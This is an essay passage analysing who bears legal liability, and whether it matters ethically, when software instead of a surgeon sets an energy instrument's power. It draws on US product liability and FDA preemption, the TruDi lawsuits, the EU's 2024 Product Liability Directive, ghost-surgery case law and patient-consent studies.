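Hospitals can decide who has to explain an injury, but a court decides who pays if the parties can't agree on compensation. Courts ask different questions about a surgeon's choice of power than about a program's, even if both choices were within the same limits. Suppose the burn at level 5 costs the patient with the thin, irradiated bowel wall $100,000 for the second operation and lost earnings.

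### When the surgeon chose the power

If the surgeon set level 5 by hand, the patient can sue her for *negligence*. The patient has to prove that the surgeon owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the patient's losses. Such cases are often decided by whether the surgeon breached that duty, which courts judge against the *standard of care*. *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a 2025 white paper for SAGES by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, describes this as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner of the same specialty would show in similar circumstances.

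The instrument's limits hardly matter to this test, because level 5 may be sensible for most tissue but careless for a damaged bowel. If the notes recorded the radiotherapy and other surgeons testified that they would have chosen level 2, the patient would have a strong case. If nothing in the notes or the look of the tissue gave warning, the surgeon probably met the standard, and the patient would get nothing. Negligence law doesn't compensate for bad luck, so some injured patients receive no compensation even when no software is involved.

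A claim against the manufacturer would be weak, because the generator delivered the level the surgeon selected. The patient could still argue that the leaflet recommended too high a starting level.

### When software chose the power

If the software selected level 5, the patient would rely mainly on *product liability*, the law on harm from defective products. US courts generally recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect occurs when one copy departs from the design, which in this instrument would usually mean a faulty part such as a bad sensor. A design defect affects every copy. The third kind is a failure to warn of a risk that the company knew or should have known about.

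In many states, a patient who alleges a design defect has to show that a safer design was feasible. She might point to a program that stays at level 3 until it gets a clear reading of the tissue. The court would then compare the device's software with that safer program, so she could win even if the device's software burned half as many patients as surgeons do.

The *learned-intermediary rule* limits failure-to-warn claims. It generally requires the maker of a prescription drug, or of a device that only clinicians use, to warn the clinician and not the patient, because the clinician can weigh the risk. If the manual said not to use automatic adjustment on irradiated tissue, the manufacturer would have a strong defence, and the patient would have a better claim against the surgeon. If the manual said nothing, the patient would generally still have to show that a warning would have changed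 what the surgeon did.

The rule suits manual adjustment, since a surgeon can use the warning each time she picks a level. With automatic adjustment, she can use it only when deciding whether to turn on the software. A warning that the program may choose too much power for thin tissue won't help her if she doesn't know the tissue is thin. The patient's lawyer could reasonably argue that a company hasn't done enough by warning somebody who can't act on the warning.

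The patient could also sue the surgeon for using or supervising the software negligently. Hashimoto and colleagues note that courts have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool, and have held them liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software without checking. Unlike a doctor reading a diagnosis on a screen, a surgeon has no time to check the power, so a fair claim would concern her earlier decisions, such as skipping the training. Overruling the software may not protect her either. In a survey that the white paper cites, rejecting an AI's advice to depart from standard care did not make members of the public less likely to hold clinicians liable.

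The hospital is a third possible defendant. It might be negligent if it bought the instrument without vetting it, didn't install safety updates or kept using software that performed badly. Suppliers sometimes add *indemnity clauses* to their contracts, which make the hospital cover the supplier's losses from lawsuits. The purchase contract, which the patient never sees, may therefore determine who finally pays.

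### When federal approval blocks the claim

Federal law may block a US patient's claim that the software was defective, even if the claim is strong. Under *preemption*, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and product liability is mostly state law. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to impose safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Courts had to decide whether a jury's verdict that a device should have had a safer design counts as such a requirement.

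In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient's claims over a pacemaker go ahead. The pacemaker was in the highest-risk class, but the Court noted that it had reached the market as substantially equivalent to an older device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which concerned a heart catheter with full premarket approval, the Court ruled 8 to 1 for the manufacturer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, the decision bars claims such as strict liability and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labelling when they go beyond federal requirements.

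According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2008), the Court distinguished the two cases by the type of FDA review. In a 510(k) review, the FDA checks whether a device is equivalent to another. In premarket approval, it checks whether the device is safe, so approval imposes federal requirements on the device's design. Neither case involved the De Novo route, through which the FDA authorised the insulin software Control-IQ.

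Patients can still bring a *parallel claim*, which alleges that the company broke a federal requirement and that state law imposes the same duty. For example, a patient could sue if the manufacturer had shipped software that differed from the approved version. But if the approved version worked as designed and still misread her tissue, she would have no parallel claim. Tschider (2021), in *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that Lohr, Riegel and a third case, *Buckman*, leave very little room for legal claims by people injured by devices that have had extensive FDA review.

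The table shows how the route to market changes the claims for the same burn at the same level.

| Version and route to market | Claim against the manufacturer | Claim against the surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, 510(k) | Weak, since the instrument obeyed the surgeon | Careless choice of power |
| Automatic, 510(k) | Defective design or missing warning | Careless use or supervision |
| Automatic, premarket approval | Only if the company broke a federal requirement | Careless use or supervision |

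Suppose the automatic version has premarket approval, the software worked as approved, the surgeon had trained on it, and nobody could have known about the radiotherapy. The patient has no claim against the surgeon, who did nothing wrong, and federal law blocks the design claim against the company, so she bears the whole $100,000. The FDA would have required premarket approval because it thought the software raised new dangers, so patients would find it hardest to sue over the instruments the agency was most worried about.

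The majority in Riegel made a serious argument for preemption: a jury sees the person a device injured but not the patients it helped, whereas the FDA weighs both. If the software burned 10 patients in 10,000 and surgeons burned 20, juries that punished the company for each of the 10 could drive a safer instrument off the market. Without preemption, manufacturers would also face different requirements in different states. The FDA can withdraw its approval if a device turns out to be unsafe, but this helps only future patients.

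Tschider accepts that preemption is useful but thinks AI weakens the case for it, because nobody can foresee all the faults of software that is opaque and keeps changing. She wants courts to consider whether the FDA reviewed the software, whether it did so separately from the hardware, and whether the technology can change after review. Her argument, like the argument that learning machines create responsibility gaps, is much weaker for a fixed program, which is the kind a cautious manufacturer would submit.

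### The TruDi lawsuits

Two pending lawsuits in Texas show how hard it can be to find out what went wrong. TruDi is a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the system would use machine learning. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Erin Ralph had a stroke after sinus surgery in June 2022, and Donna Fernihough had one on the day of her May 2023 operation. The women had the same surgeon, and both allege that he injured a carotid artery because the system misled him.

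Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent added the AI partly as a marketing tool and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says that it distributed TruDi but didn't design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The surgeon had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. Those payments might give a court reason to question his evidence, but they don't show who caused the strokes.

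Before she sued Acclarent, Ralph asked for an order making the company testify and hand over documents. She wanted to know whether to blame the surgeon, the specialist monitoring her nerves, or Acclarent's navigation system. Her lawyer said the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the artery, and the monitoring company had indicated that everything seemed to be working. The lawyer also feared federal law might preempt a claim against Acclarent. A trial judge granted the order, but the Texas Court of Appeals, in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024), told the judge to withdraw it because Ralph had not shown that the benefit of an early deposition outweighed the burden on the company. The court noted that she already had some evidence, and it did not decide whether the system was defective.

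The FDA's records don't settle the matter either. The agency received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the AI was added and at least 100 in the roughly four years after, about nine times as many per year. Like the insufflator reports, these don't include the number of operations that went well, so the rate per operation may not have risen. News of the lawsuits may also have prompted more reports. According to Reuters, the reports often lack detail, several may concern the same incident, and the FDA says they can't be used alone to assign blame. The increase is still a good reason to investigate the individual operations.

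TruDi also differs from the imagined instrument in that its AI informs the surgeon and doesn't adjust a setting. Surgical Robotics Technology's launch notice, *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology*, describes the AI as helping with planning and real-time feedback. A person therefore still decided where each instrument went. In a case about automatic power, the patient would not have to prove that the software had misled anyone, because the software would have chosen the power level.

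### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes it easier to sue over software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so two patients burned on the same day could have different rights if one hospital used an older device.

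The directive defines software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, foreseeable uses, any ability to keep learning after sale, and recalls. The manufacturer could point out that the power stayed within the limits, but a court would also have to consider how the software chose level 5.

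Several rules would help the patient with the burned bowel:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, as long as she shows that what it presumes is likely. The company may rebut the presumption.
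- A mistake by the surgeon doesn't reduce what the company owes the patient, though the company may be able to recover some of the money from the surgeon under national law.
- A contract cannot limit the company's liability to the patient.
- The company remains liable for a defect in a later software update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety, while it keeps control of the software.

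A company can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence would be hard to use for irradiated tissue, since surgeons have long known that radiotherapy damages the bowel and engineers could have tested for it. The EU directive has no equivalent of Riegel. A company can argue that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement, but regulatory approval of its own design would not normally be enough.

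The patient could still lose the case. The directive doesn't say whether people are entitled to expect software to do as well as a typical surgeon, an expert or the best available program. It does say that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, so a manufacturer that never recorded the instrument's readings would have none to hand over. The presumption for excessively difficult cases could then be very important to the patient's claim.

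Most countries have been slow to implement the directive. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only three of the 27 member states as finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had draft laws, and five had made no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can also order third parties such as suppliers and regulators to disclose evidence. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still published no draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, though its government said it would be on time.

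National laws will also differ on some points. Finland, for example, will continue to deny companies the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith also notes that Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold for the presumption in technically difficult cases, which may conflict with the directive.

The directive wouldn't have solved Ralph's problem completely, because its right to evidence begins once a claimant has gone to court. At a hearing on the German bill, a consumer federation asked for a right to information before a lawsuit. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, saw little need for one because he expected companies to show their evidence early if it would discourage a hopeless claim, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). This seems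 right for companies whose evidence supports them, but those with damaging evidence would have good reason to wait. An industry representative at the same hearing objected that the bill went further than EU law required and could make products more expensive.

Claims against a surgeon or hospital for careless use still depend on national law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing back separate rules on AI liability. In October 2026, the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed that software should count as a product. According to The Legal 500's *First Sight Of Landmark Proposals To Reshape Product Liability* (2026), the Law Commission also suggested that courts should not have to accept a risk assessment made before sale, which may have relied on incomplete information. That would be nearly the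 opposite of the US rule for devices with premarket approval. The Law Commission expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027.

### Other proposals

Frank Pasquale, a US law professor, has proposed *strict liability* for machines that replace a clinician and ordinary negligence rules for machines that assist one. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from its product even if it took every reasonable precaution. This would help a patient whose surgeon had no real control. But the imagined instrument replaces the surgeon's judgement about power and assists with everything else, so courts would have to decide which rule applies to each task. A manufacturer might also add a confirmation button and argue that the software only assists.

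Hashimoto and colleagues concentrate on hospitals and surgeons. They recommend that surgeons be certified for each AI tool, including its known failures and when to override it. If a surgeon used a tool without certification and didn't tell the patient, the patient could have another claim, for breach of the duty to obtain informed consent, even if the surgeon operated properly. The patient would not have this claim if the surgeon was certified. The white paper also suggests building restrictions into the tools. For example, the instrument could require staff to answer a question about past radiotherapy before automatic adjustment starts, which might have prevented the burn.

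In Switzerland, surgeons can also face criminal charges if they injure a patient through negligence. Members of an operating team may normally trust one another to work carefully unless something suggests otherwise. Courts have applied this *principle of trust* only to people, so a surgeon who delegates a task to a robot has to supervise it and is generally responsible for its mistakes. One proposal would extend the principle to robots with a recognised safety certification, such as the one behind Europe's CE mark. Surgeons would still have to understand the robot, tell patients about it and respond to visible faults.

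Swiss law already excuses a surgeon if a careful colleague could not have regained control in time. Further protection from prosecution would therefore matter most when she had time to step in but no particular reason to check. It would be fair only if the certifier had examined the adjustment rule as well as the limits. It also wouldn't pay for the patient's second operation.

A compensation fund would pay without anyone deciding who was at fault. The EU directive allows countries to use such schemes when there is no liable company or the liable company cannot pay, preferably without using public money. The German consumer federation suggested an industry-financed fund if cases show a need for one, modelled on the country's fund for travellers whose tour operator goes bankrupt.

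### Whether moving liability prevents harm

A company that must pay for burns has a financial reason to prevent them. Suppose surgeons use the automatic version in 100,000 operations a year, and it burns 10 patients in 10,000, or 100 a year, each with losses of $100,000. If the company pays for every burn, it owes $10 million a year, so a $3 million improvement that halved the burns would pay for itself within eight months. If federal law blocks patients' claims, the improvement saves the company nothing in damages, though the company might still make it to avoid a recall or protect its reputation.

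But liability that depends on who adjusts the setting can discourage companies from replacing a dangerous method with a safer one. The table assumes that surgeons burn 20 patients in 10,000 and are negligent in 5 of those cases, while the software burns 10.

| Version and rule, per 10,000 operations | Burns | Surgeons or hospital pay | Manufacturer pays | Patients without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
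| Manual, negligence | 20 | $500,000 | $0 | 15 |
| Automatic, manufacturer pays for every burn | 10 | $0 | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| Automatic, claims preempted and surgeons careful | 10 | $0 | $0 | 10 |

In the second row, the software halves the number of burns, but the manufacturer now owes $1 million that it did not owe for the manual version. To cover this, it could add $100 to the price of each operation. If the hospital covers its surgeons' liability, it saves only $50 per operation in damages, so it breaks even only if each avoided burn saves it another $50,000 in other costs. Otherwise it has a financial reason to keep the manual version, which injures twice as many patients. In the third row, the manufacturer has no such disincentive to sell the software, but injured patients bear the costs of their injuries.

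Applying the same rule to both versions would remove the distortion. If a fund compensated every burned patient and charged hospitals according to each version's record of burns, hospitals would pay $200 per operation for manual adjustment and $100 for automatic adjustment. Hospitals would then have a reason to choose the safer version, and manufacturers would have a reason to improve their software. A flat charge would not create these incentives. To count burns accurately, the fund would have to audit patients' records instead of relying on hospitals, whose charges would rise with the burns they reported.

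Liability, like accountability, prevents the most harm when it falls on whoever can remove the cause. For burns caused by the adjustment rule, that is the manufacturer. Making surgeons pay for those burns might encourage them to read a patient's notes before turning the software on, though insurance would weaken that incentive. Surgeons should remain liable for their own careless decisions about when and where to use the instrument.

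## Whether it matters in itself who makes the adjustment

Suppose a fund compensates every patient burned by the energy instrument, and hospitals investigate every burn. Suppose also that the manual and automatic versions pose the same risk to each patient, say 20 in 10,000, and are equally prone to shared faults. If a patient still doesn't want software to choose the power, her objection can't be about danger, blame or money. Either she has no good objection, or there is some other reason why a person should choose.

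### Agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons

Philosophers divide reasons for action into agent-neutral and agent-relative ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in 1970, calling them "objective" and "subjective". Derek Parfit introduced the present names in 1984, and Nagel then adopted them. In 1986 Nagel defined a reason as agent-relative if its general form includes "an essential reference to the person who has it", and as agent-neutral otherwise.

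Suppose a phone call would cheer up a friend. If the reason to call is that it would make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and calling a stranger who would enjoy it as much is just as good. If the reason is that it would make the caller's own friend happy, it is agent-relative. Parfit drew the same distinction between moral theories, calling them agent-neutral if they give everyone the same aims and agent-relative if they give different people different aims.

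A surgeon might have any of these reasons, where *p* is any person and *A* any action:

- If *A* will spare someone a burn, *p* has a reason to do *A*.
- If *A* will spare one of *p*'s own patients a burn, *p* has a reason to do *A*.
- If *p* has promised a patient to do *A* personally, *p* has a reason to do *A*.

Everyone has a reason to spare someone a burn, so that reason is agent-neutral. A surgeon's reasons to look after her own patients and keep her own promises are agent-relative, because they refer to her. Of these reasons, only a promise to set the power herself gives her a reason to do so. Loyalty to her patients gives her a reason to choose whichever option is safer for them, and here the two are equally safe. So even if doctors have special duties to their patients, it doesn't follow that they should make the adjustment themselves.

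According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Nagel also recognised reasons not to maltreat people that go beyond reducing the total amount of maltreatment. For example, a surgeon may not injure one patient to stop a colleague from injuring two. These reasons don't favour manual adjustment either, because a surgeon who takes proper care but burns a patient by accident has not maltreated her, whether the surgeon adjusted the device by hand or used equally safe software.

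### The case for indifference

The patient wants the operation to succeed and doesn't want to be burned. She is unconscious while the instrument is in use, and a burn hurts just as much afterwards whoever chose the power. She probably doesn't care whether a person or a thermostat controls the temperature of the machine that sterilises the instruments, as long as it works, and on this view the same is true of the power setting.

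People who think it matters in itself that a surgeon makes the adjustment should be willing to accept some extra risk for it. Suppose the software improved slightly and burned 19 patients in 10,000, while surgeons still burned 20. A patient who insisted on a surgeon would be accepting an additional risk of 1 in 10,000, which is small for something she values. If the software burned only 10, the additional risk would be ten times as large. She may still make that choice for herself, but a hospital that made it for 10,000 patients would cause 10 extra burns for a value that many of them might not share. Someone who would not accept even one extra burn thinks that who makes the adjustment matters only when the risks are equal.

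Most people would mind if an equally good surgeon secretly took the place of the one they chose. This is awkward for the view that only the outcome matters, which implies that they should not mind.

### Ghost surgery

Lawyers use the term "ghost surgery" for an operation by a surgeon to whom the patient has not consented (Lundmark, 1996, *Surgery by an Unauthorized Surgeon as a Battery*). The leading case is *Perna v. Pirozzi* (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 1983). Before an operation to remove kidney stones in May 1977, Thomas Perna signed a consent form that named Dr Pirozzi. He testified that he had asked for Pirozzi, who had treated him before. Pirozzi was off duty that day, and two other members of his medical group operated without knowing that the form named only him. The group regularly decided just before each operation who would perform it. Perna learned that other surgeons had operated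 when complications brought him back to hospital the next month.

The court held that, except in an emergency, patients have a right to decide who operates on them as well as whether anyone does. A surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits *battery*, or unlawful touching, even if the operation is skilful and does the patient good. An uninjured patient can still recover a token sum, and a jury may add damages for the distress of finding out. Pirozzi had not touched Perna, so the claim against him was for breaking his agreement and his duty of care, and Perna would have to prove that he had suffered harm. The court did not decide whether Perna's account was true, but ordered a new trial because the first judge had wrongly excluded some evidence.

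Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter could still defend this ruling. If patients could sue only after a bad result, hospitals would have little reason to stop substituting surgeons, and some of the substitutes would be worse. But the judges based the ruling on the patient's right to control his own body. Perna gave one man permission to cut him open, and the two others did not have that permission, however good they were. Permission is agent-relative, meaning that it makes an act acceptable for one person and not for another.

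According to the LSU Law Center's *Ghost Surgery*, people do not regard surgeons as interchangeable, and a patient's choice of surgeon matters as much as consent to the operation. That is a good reason to forbid secret substitutions, but it doesn't show that patients are owed any particular kind of surgeon. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, the court accepted that a patient may agree to let any member of a group practice operate. Who operated mattered in that case because Perna had chosen a surgeon and the doctors ignored his choice.

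### Whether the reasoning extends to software

An undisclosed power algorithm would be a much smaller substitution than the one in Perna's case, because the surgeon the patient chose still holds the instrument and decides where to cut. A later New Jersey case about an assistant is closer. In *Walter Starozytnyk et al. v. Dr. Steven M. Reich* (2005), a patient said he had agreed to a spinal operation because his surgeon promised that a particular vascular surgeon would do part of it, but another vascular surgeon did that part. Even assuming the promise had been made, the appeal court ruled that the main surgeon had not committed battery, because he had consent to operate and did operate. The patient's other claims failed because he had no evidence that the switch had injured or distressed him. He had dropped his claims against the assisting doctors, and the court declined to say whether those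 would have succeeded.

A New Jersey patient who learned after surgery that software had set the power would probably have to argue that she had not given informed consent. She would have to show that the surgeon withheld information a reasonable patient would need, that the undisclosed risk injured her, and that a reasonable person would have refused the operation if told. If the software and the surgeon posed equal risks, the last point would be very hard to prove. A patient who objected to software on principle but was not harmed would almost certainly get no compensation.

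The case would be closer to Perna's if the surgeon had promised to set every power level herself, or if a robot had done the whole operation while she was out of the building. Even then, the software would not be the ghost surgeon, since a program can't be sued for touching anyone. The patient's complaint would be against whoever switched it on without permission.

### Duty, care and reasons

The court in Perna also reprinted an opinion of the American Medical Association, which states that a surgeon "cannot properly delegate to another the duties which he is required to perform personally". The opinion does not list those duties but makes them depend on the agreement with the patient, and it allows the surgeon to use assistants as the operation reasonably requires. It therefore does not necessarily rule out letting software set the power.

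Surgeons already delegate a great deal, including the patient's breathing, which an anaesthetist manages. But they can't plausibly delegate the duty to see that the patient is well cared for, by choosing competent help, staying with the patient and stepping in when they can. They can do all of this with the automatic version. Using software they had no good reason to trust would be a failure of care, even if the software happened to work.

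A different objection is that software doesn't care about the patient. Van Kolfschooten (2024) argues in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* that AI is still incapable of empathy and that automated medical decisions risk reducing people to numbers. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the common argument that people decide so badly that machines must be better, because they think it leaves out the emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people.

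These are serious points about telling a patient she has cancer or deciding whether to stop treatment, but they have less force for a 4.5-second cut, when the surgeon is judging tissue and the patient is asleep. The surgeon's compassion can still affect which instrument she picks, how long she spends reading the notes and how she explains a complication. She can also give her reasons for using the software.

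Some patients may still value having a person who cares whether they are hurt make the choices while they are helpless. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative values does not account well for such cases. In her view, values are shared between people and depend on the structure of their personal relations. Applied to surgery, this suggests asking whether the surgeon and the patient could both accept the arrangement if they knew what it was. Using software passes that test if the surgeon is open about it and the patient agrees, but not if the surgeon hides it.

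### A right to a human decision

Some people think everyone should have a legal right to a human decision, whatever she agreed with her doctor. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined whether such a right has a good justification. He was writing about decisions by governments, such as welfare and bail, and considered four possible grounds:

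- *Accuracy.* Huq found that machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. In the surgical case the risks are equal by assumption, so accuracy favours neither.
- *Taking part.* People want to be heard and to give reasons. An anaesthetised patient can't do this with a surgeon or a program. Beforehand she can do it with both versions, for example by asking for a lower maximum near a nerve.
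- *The quality of the reasoning.* A decision might be objectionable because it ignores the individual. The automatic version takes a reading of this patient's tissue, so its choice is at least partly individual.
- *Harm to others.* Automatic adjustment might cost surgeons their skill and so endanger later patients, but that is a worry about outcomes.

Huq concluded that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision, and proposed a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He also doubted that human decisions are always more dignified, since an official who judges a person hastily may humiliate her. He suggested that the wish for a human reviewer might be "little more than an aesthetic preference". Acting on that preference can lead to worse results. In 2018, under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, dropped a very effective program for locating defective water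 pipes and went back to human choices, which found far fewer.

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese agrees with Huq and predicts that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a right to challenge an AI decision, in addition to rules that apply before it is made. This could be very useful for a loan application. But a patient can't contest a power level in the second before it burns her, so she could only challenge the earlier decision to use the software.

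Philosophical arguments may not settle whether a right to a human decision comes to exist. Shany (2023) notes that people who campaign for new human rights have relied on broad political support as well as moral claims and an analysis of the problem. This right has some political support. In 2022 the White House published a blueprint under which people could opt out of automated systems "where appropriate". *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026) describes a proposed EU charter that would give patients the right to refuse automated medical decisions and the right to meaningful human contact.

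Medicine also differs from Huq's examples because a competent patient can refuse an operation for any reason, including a dislike of software, while a defendant can't decline to be sentenced. But the right to refuse has limits. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (2023) points out that professionals decide how to process samples and which treatments to offer. The power setting falls somewhere between a treatment and a laboratory method, because it acts directly on the patient's body but resembles the choice of stitches and blades, which surgeons make without asking her.

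Van Kolfschooten finds that patients in the EU have no established right to refuse automated medical decisions as such. Their right to physical integrity lets them refuse surgery by an autonomous robot, but it doesn't guarantee them an alternative without AI. Article 22 of the GDPR may cover fully automated devices, in which case using health data would generally require the patient's explicit consent or a public-interest justification. It is unclear whether the article applies when a professional is involved, because only meaningful involvement takes a decision outside its scope, and a surgeon who can't react before the burn might not be meaningfully involved.

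### Four variants

Changing the case slightly helps to separate the possible objections. In each row of the table the risk to the patient is the same.

| Who sets the power | Does the surgeon's own judgement determine the level? | Is she thinking about the level during this cut? | Has the patient agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trainee, within limits the surgeon sets | Only the limits | Only if she watches the dial | Only if someone told her |
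| Software that replays what the surgeon would have chosen | Yes | No | Only if someone told her |
| Software that the surgeon wrote | Yes, in advance | No | Only if someone told her |
| Software, at the patient's request | No | No | Yes |

A trainee might turn the device's dial while the surgeon cuts. Under the American Medical Association's opinion, a surgeon must tell the patient if a trainee will perform the operation under the surgeon's guidance, but turning the dial is probably just assistance. The trainee and the software have the same role, since each picks a level within limits that the surgeon has approved. Anyone who objects only to the software therefore has to name something the trainee adds. A trainee can sympathise with the patient and will use the experience to treat others, but neither makes this patient's operation go any better. A hospital that tells patients about trainees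 with this role should probably tell them about the software too.

If a program always picked the level the surgeon would have picked, at the same instant, every patient would get the same heat and the same patients would be burned. A patient could object only that the surgeon didn't make the choice herself, since the quality of the judgement would be the same. That complaint seems weak unless the surgeon had promised to make the choice, in which case the wrong is the broken promise.

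If the surgeon wrote the program, patients who chose her for her judgement might be content with it, because the rule is hers. Others want her attention, which a rule she wrote before meeting them doesn't provide. She may also earn money whenever a hospital buys the software. If so, she should tell patients, because the money gives her a reason to recommend the automatic version even if it is no better.

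Suppose a patient asks for the software, perhaps because a surgeon using a manual instrument burned her in an earlier operation. If her new surgeon agrees to use it and then adjusts the power by hand without needing to, the surgeon breaks an agreement about who will do what, as Pirozzi allegedly did. A right to a human decision that patients couldn't give up would force a human decision on this patient against her wishes. If there is a right here, it is better understood as a right to choose who makes the adjustment.

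### What researchers and patients say

The most detailed interviews on this question are about adaptive brain stimulators, whose software adjusts the stimulation within limits that a clinician sets. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of whom worked on trials of these devices. Of these, 57% raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over the stimulation, fewer than raised data privacy (91%), safety (83%) or informed consent (74%).

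Some researchers feared that patients would feel controlled by a computer, especially if it adjusted their mood rather than a tremor. Others thought the problem manageable, because patients in some trials could switch back to conventional stimulation at any time. Several did not want patients to have too much control. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, the device may stimulate the brain's reward system, and a patient might overuse it.

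One researcher doubted that patients can really consent to stimulation that changes from moment to moment, since the treatment itself seems to keep changing. But patients regularly consent to anaesthesia without approving each dose. They agree to a method and to the person in charge of it, and could agree to an adjustment rule and its limits in the same way. Another researcher suggested that the device could alert the patient before a change and let her override it, which might work for someone awake at home but not for a patient under anaesthetic.

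Patients seem less concerned than researchers. For *Patient, Caregiver, and Decliner Perspectives on Whether to Enroll*, Outram, Muñoz and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 patients in trials of adaptive stimulation, 20 caregivers and 10 people who had declined to join. Nobody gave automatic adjustment as a reason for or against joining. Seven of the ten who declined had practical reasons, such as the distance to the hospital, and five were wary of a new technology. Outram and colleagues caution that they asked for people's main reasons, so weaker feelings about automation might not have come up. Some patients found the trial less risky because doctors could turn the adaptive part off.

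Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease who received conventional stimulators. The researchers expected patients to want more control over the settings after surgery, but patients wanted less. Before the operation, 54% of those with complete interviews mentioned reasons for wanting no control, and six months later 77% did. Over the same period, patients came to feel more in control of their lives. The two changes were only moderately correlated (−0.31).

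Patients may therefore care more about what a treatment lets them do than about who adjusts it. But the people in this study wanted to leave the settings to doctors and technicians they trusted, and may not have felt the same about software. None of the three studies asked people to choose between a clinician and a program when the risk was the same.

Studies of medical AI find that people want a say in its use. In the focus groups in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2021), patients wanted to be able to opt out of AI tools and dispute their recommendations. In a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (2025), many respondents thought patients should be free to reject AI even when that was unwise. Some wondered whether patients could still refuse once doctors had lost the skill to work without AI.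 Both studies recorded opinions about AI in general, mostly for diagnosis or advice, so they are only a rough guide to what people would think of software adjusting a power setting.

### What to tell the patient

Patients don't need to hear about every automatic function in an operating theatre. It is reasonable to tell them when the software makes a choice that the surgeon would otherwise make and a bad choice could injure them. The imagined instrument clearly meets both conditions. Ethicon's adaptive shears, which only turn the power down, might need no more than a line on the consent form.

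Chappell and Teven discuss an imaginary patient who is uneasy that a machine will perform parts of her operation, and recommend that the surgeon explain when those parts occur and what the surgeon does during them. The explanation can be short. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (2025) proposes a disclosure that takes 60 to 90 seconds, with one sentence saying that AI is involved, a plain-language summary of its limits, an optional longer explanation and a quick check that the patient has understood. The suggested wording is that AI will "assist" the clinician and that a human remains responsible. That would be misleading for this instrument, because the software would choose the power by itself.

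A surgeon could instead tell the patient:

- that software will choose the power during each cut, within fixed limits, while she holds the instrument and decides where to cut;
- that she can stop the instrument, but may not be able to react in time to prevent a burn;
- how often each version burns patients, and whether anything in this patient's history, such as radiotherapy, makes the software less reliable;
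- whether the manual version is available, and how often she still uses it;
- whether she has any financial interest in the software.

Chappell and Teven think the surgeon should respect a patient's refusal even when the AI gives better results, and refer her to a colleague if the surgeon isn't comfortable with the older method. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) adds that a right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative. But *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026), which is about language models, argues that demands for parallel staff or systems are weaker and that hospitals must weigh them against safety, fairness and cost. For the energy instrument, a manual mode on the same generator would cost little. The main expense would be keeping surgeons practised in using it, which a hospital should do anyway in case the software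 fails.

Disclosure also shouldn't be used to pass responsibility to the patient, as one participant in the PEG-AI survey feared. By signing, she gives the surgeon permission to use the software, but she doesn't become responsible for a bad adjustment rule that she couldn't check.
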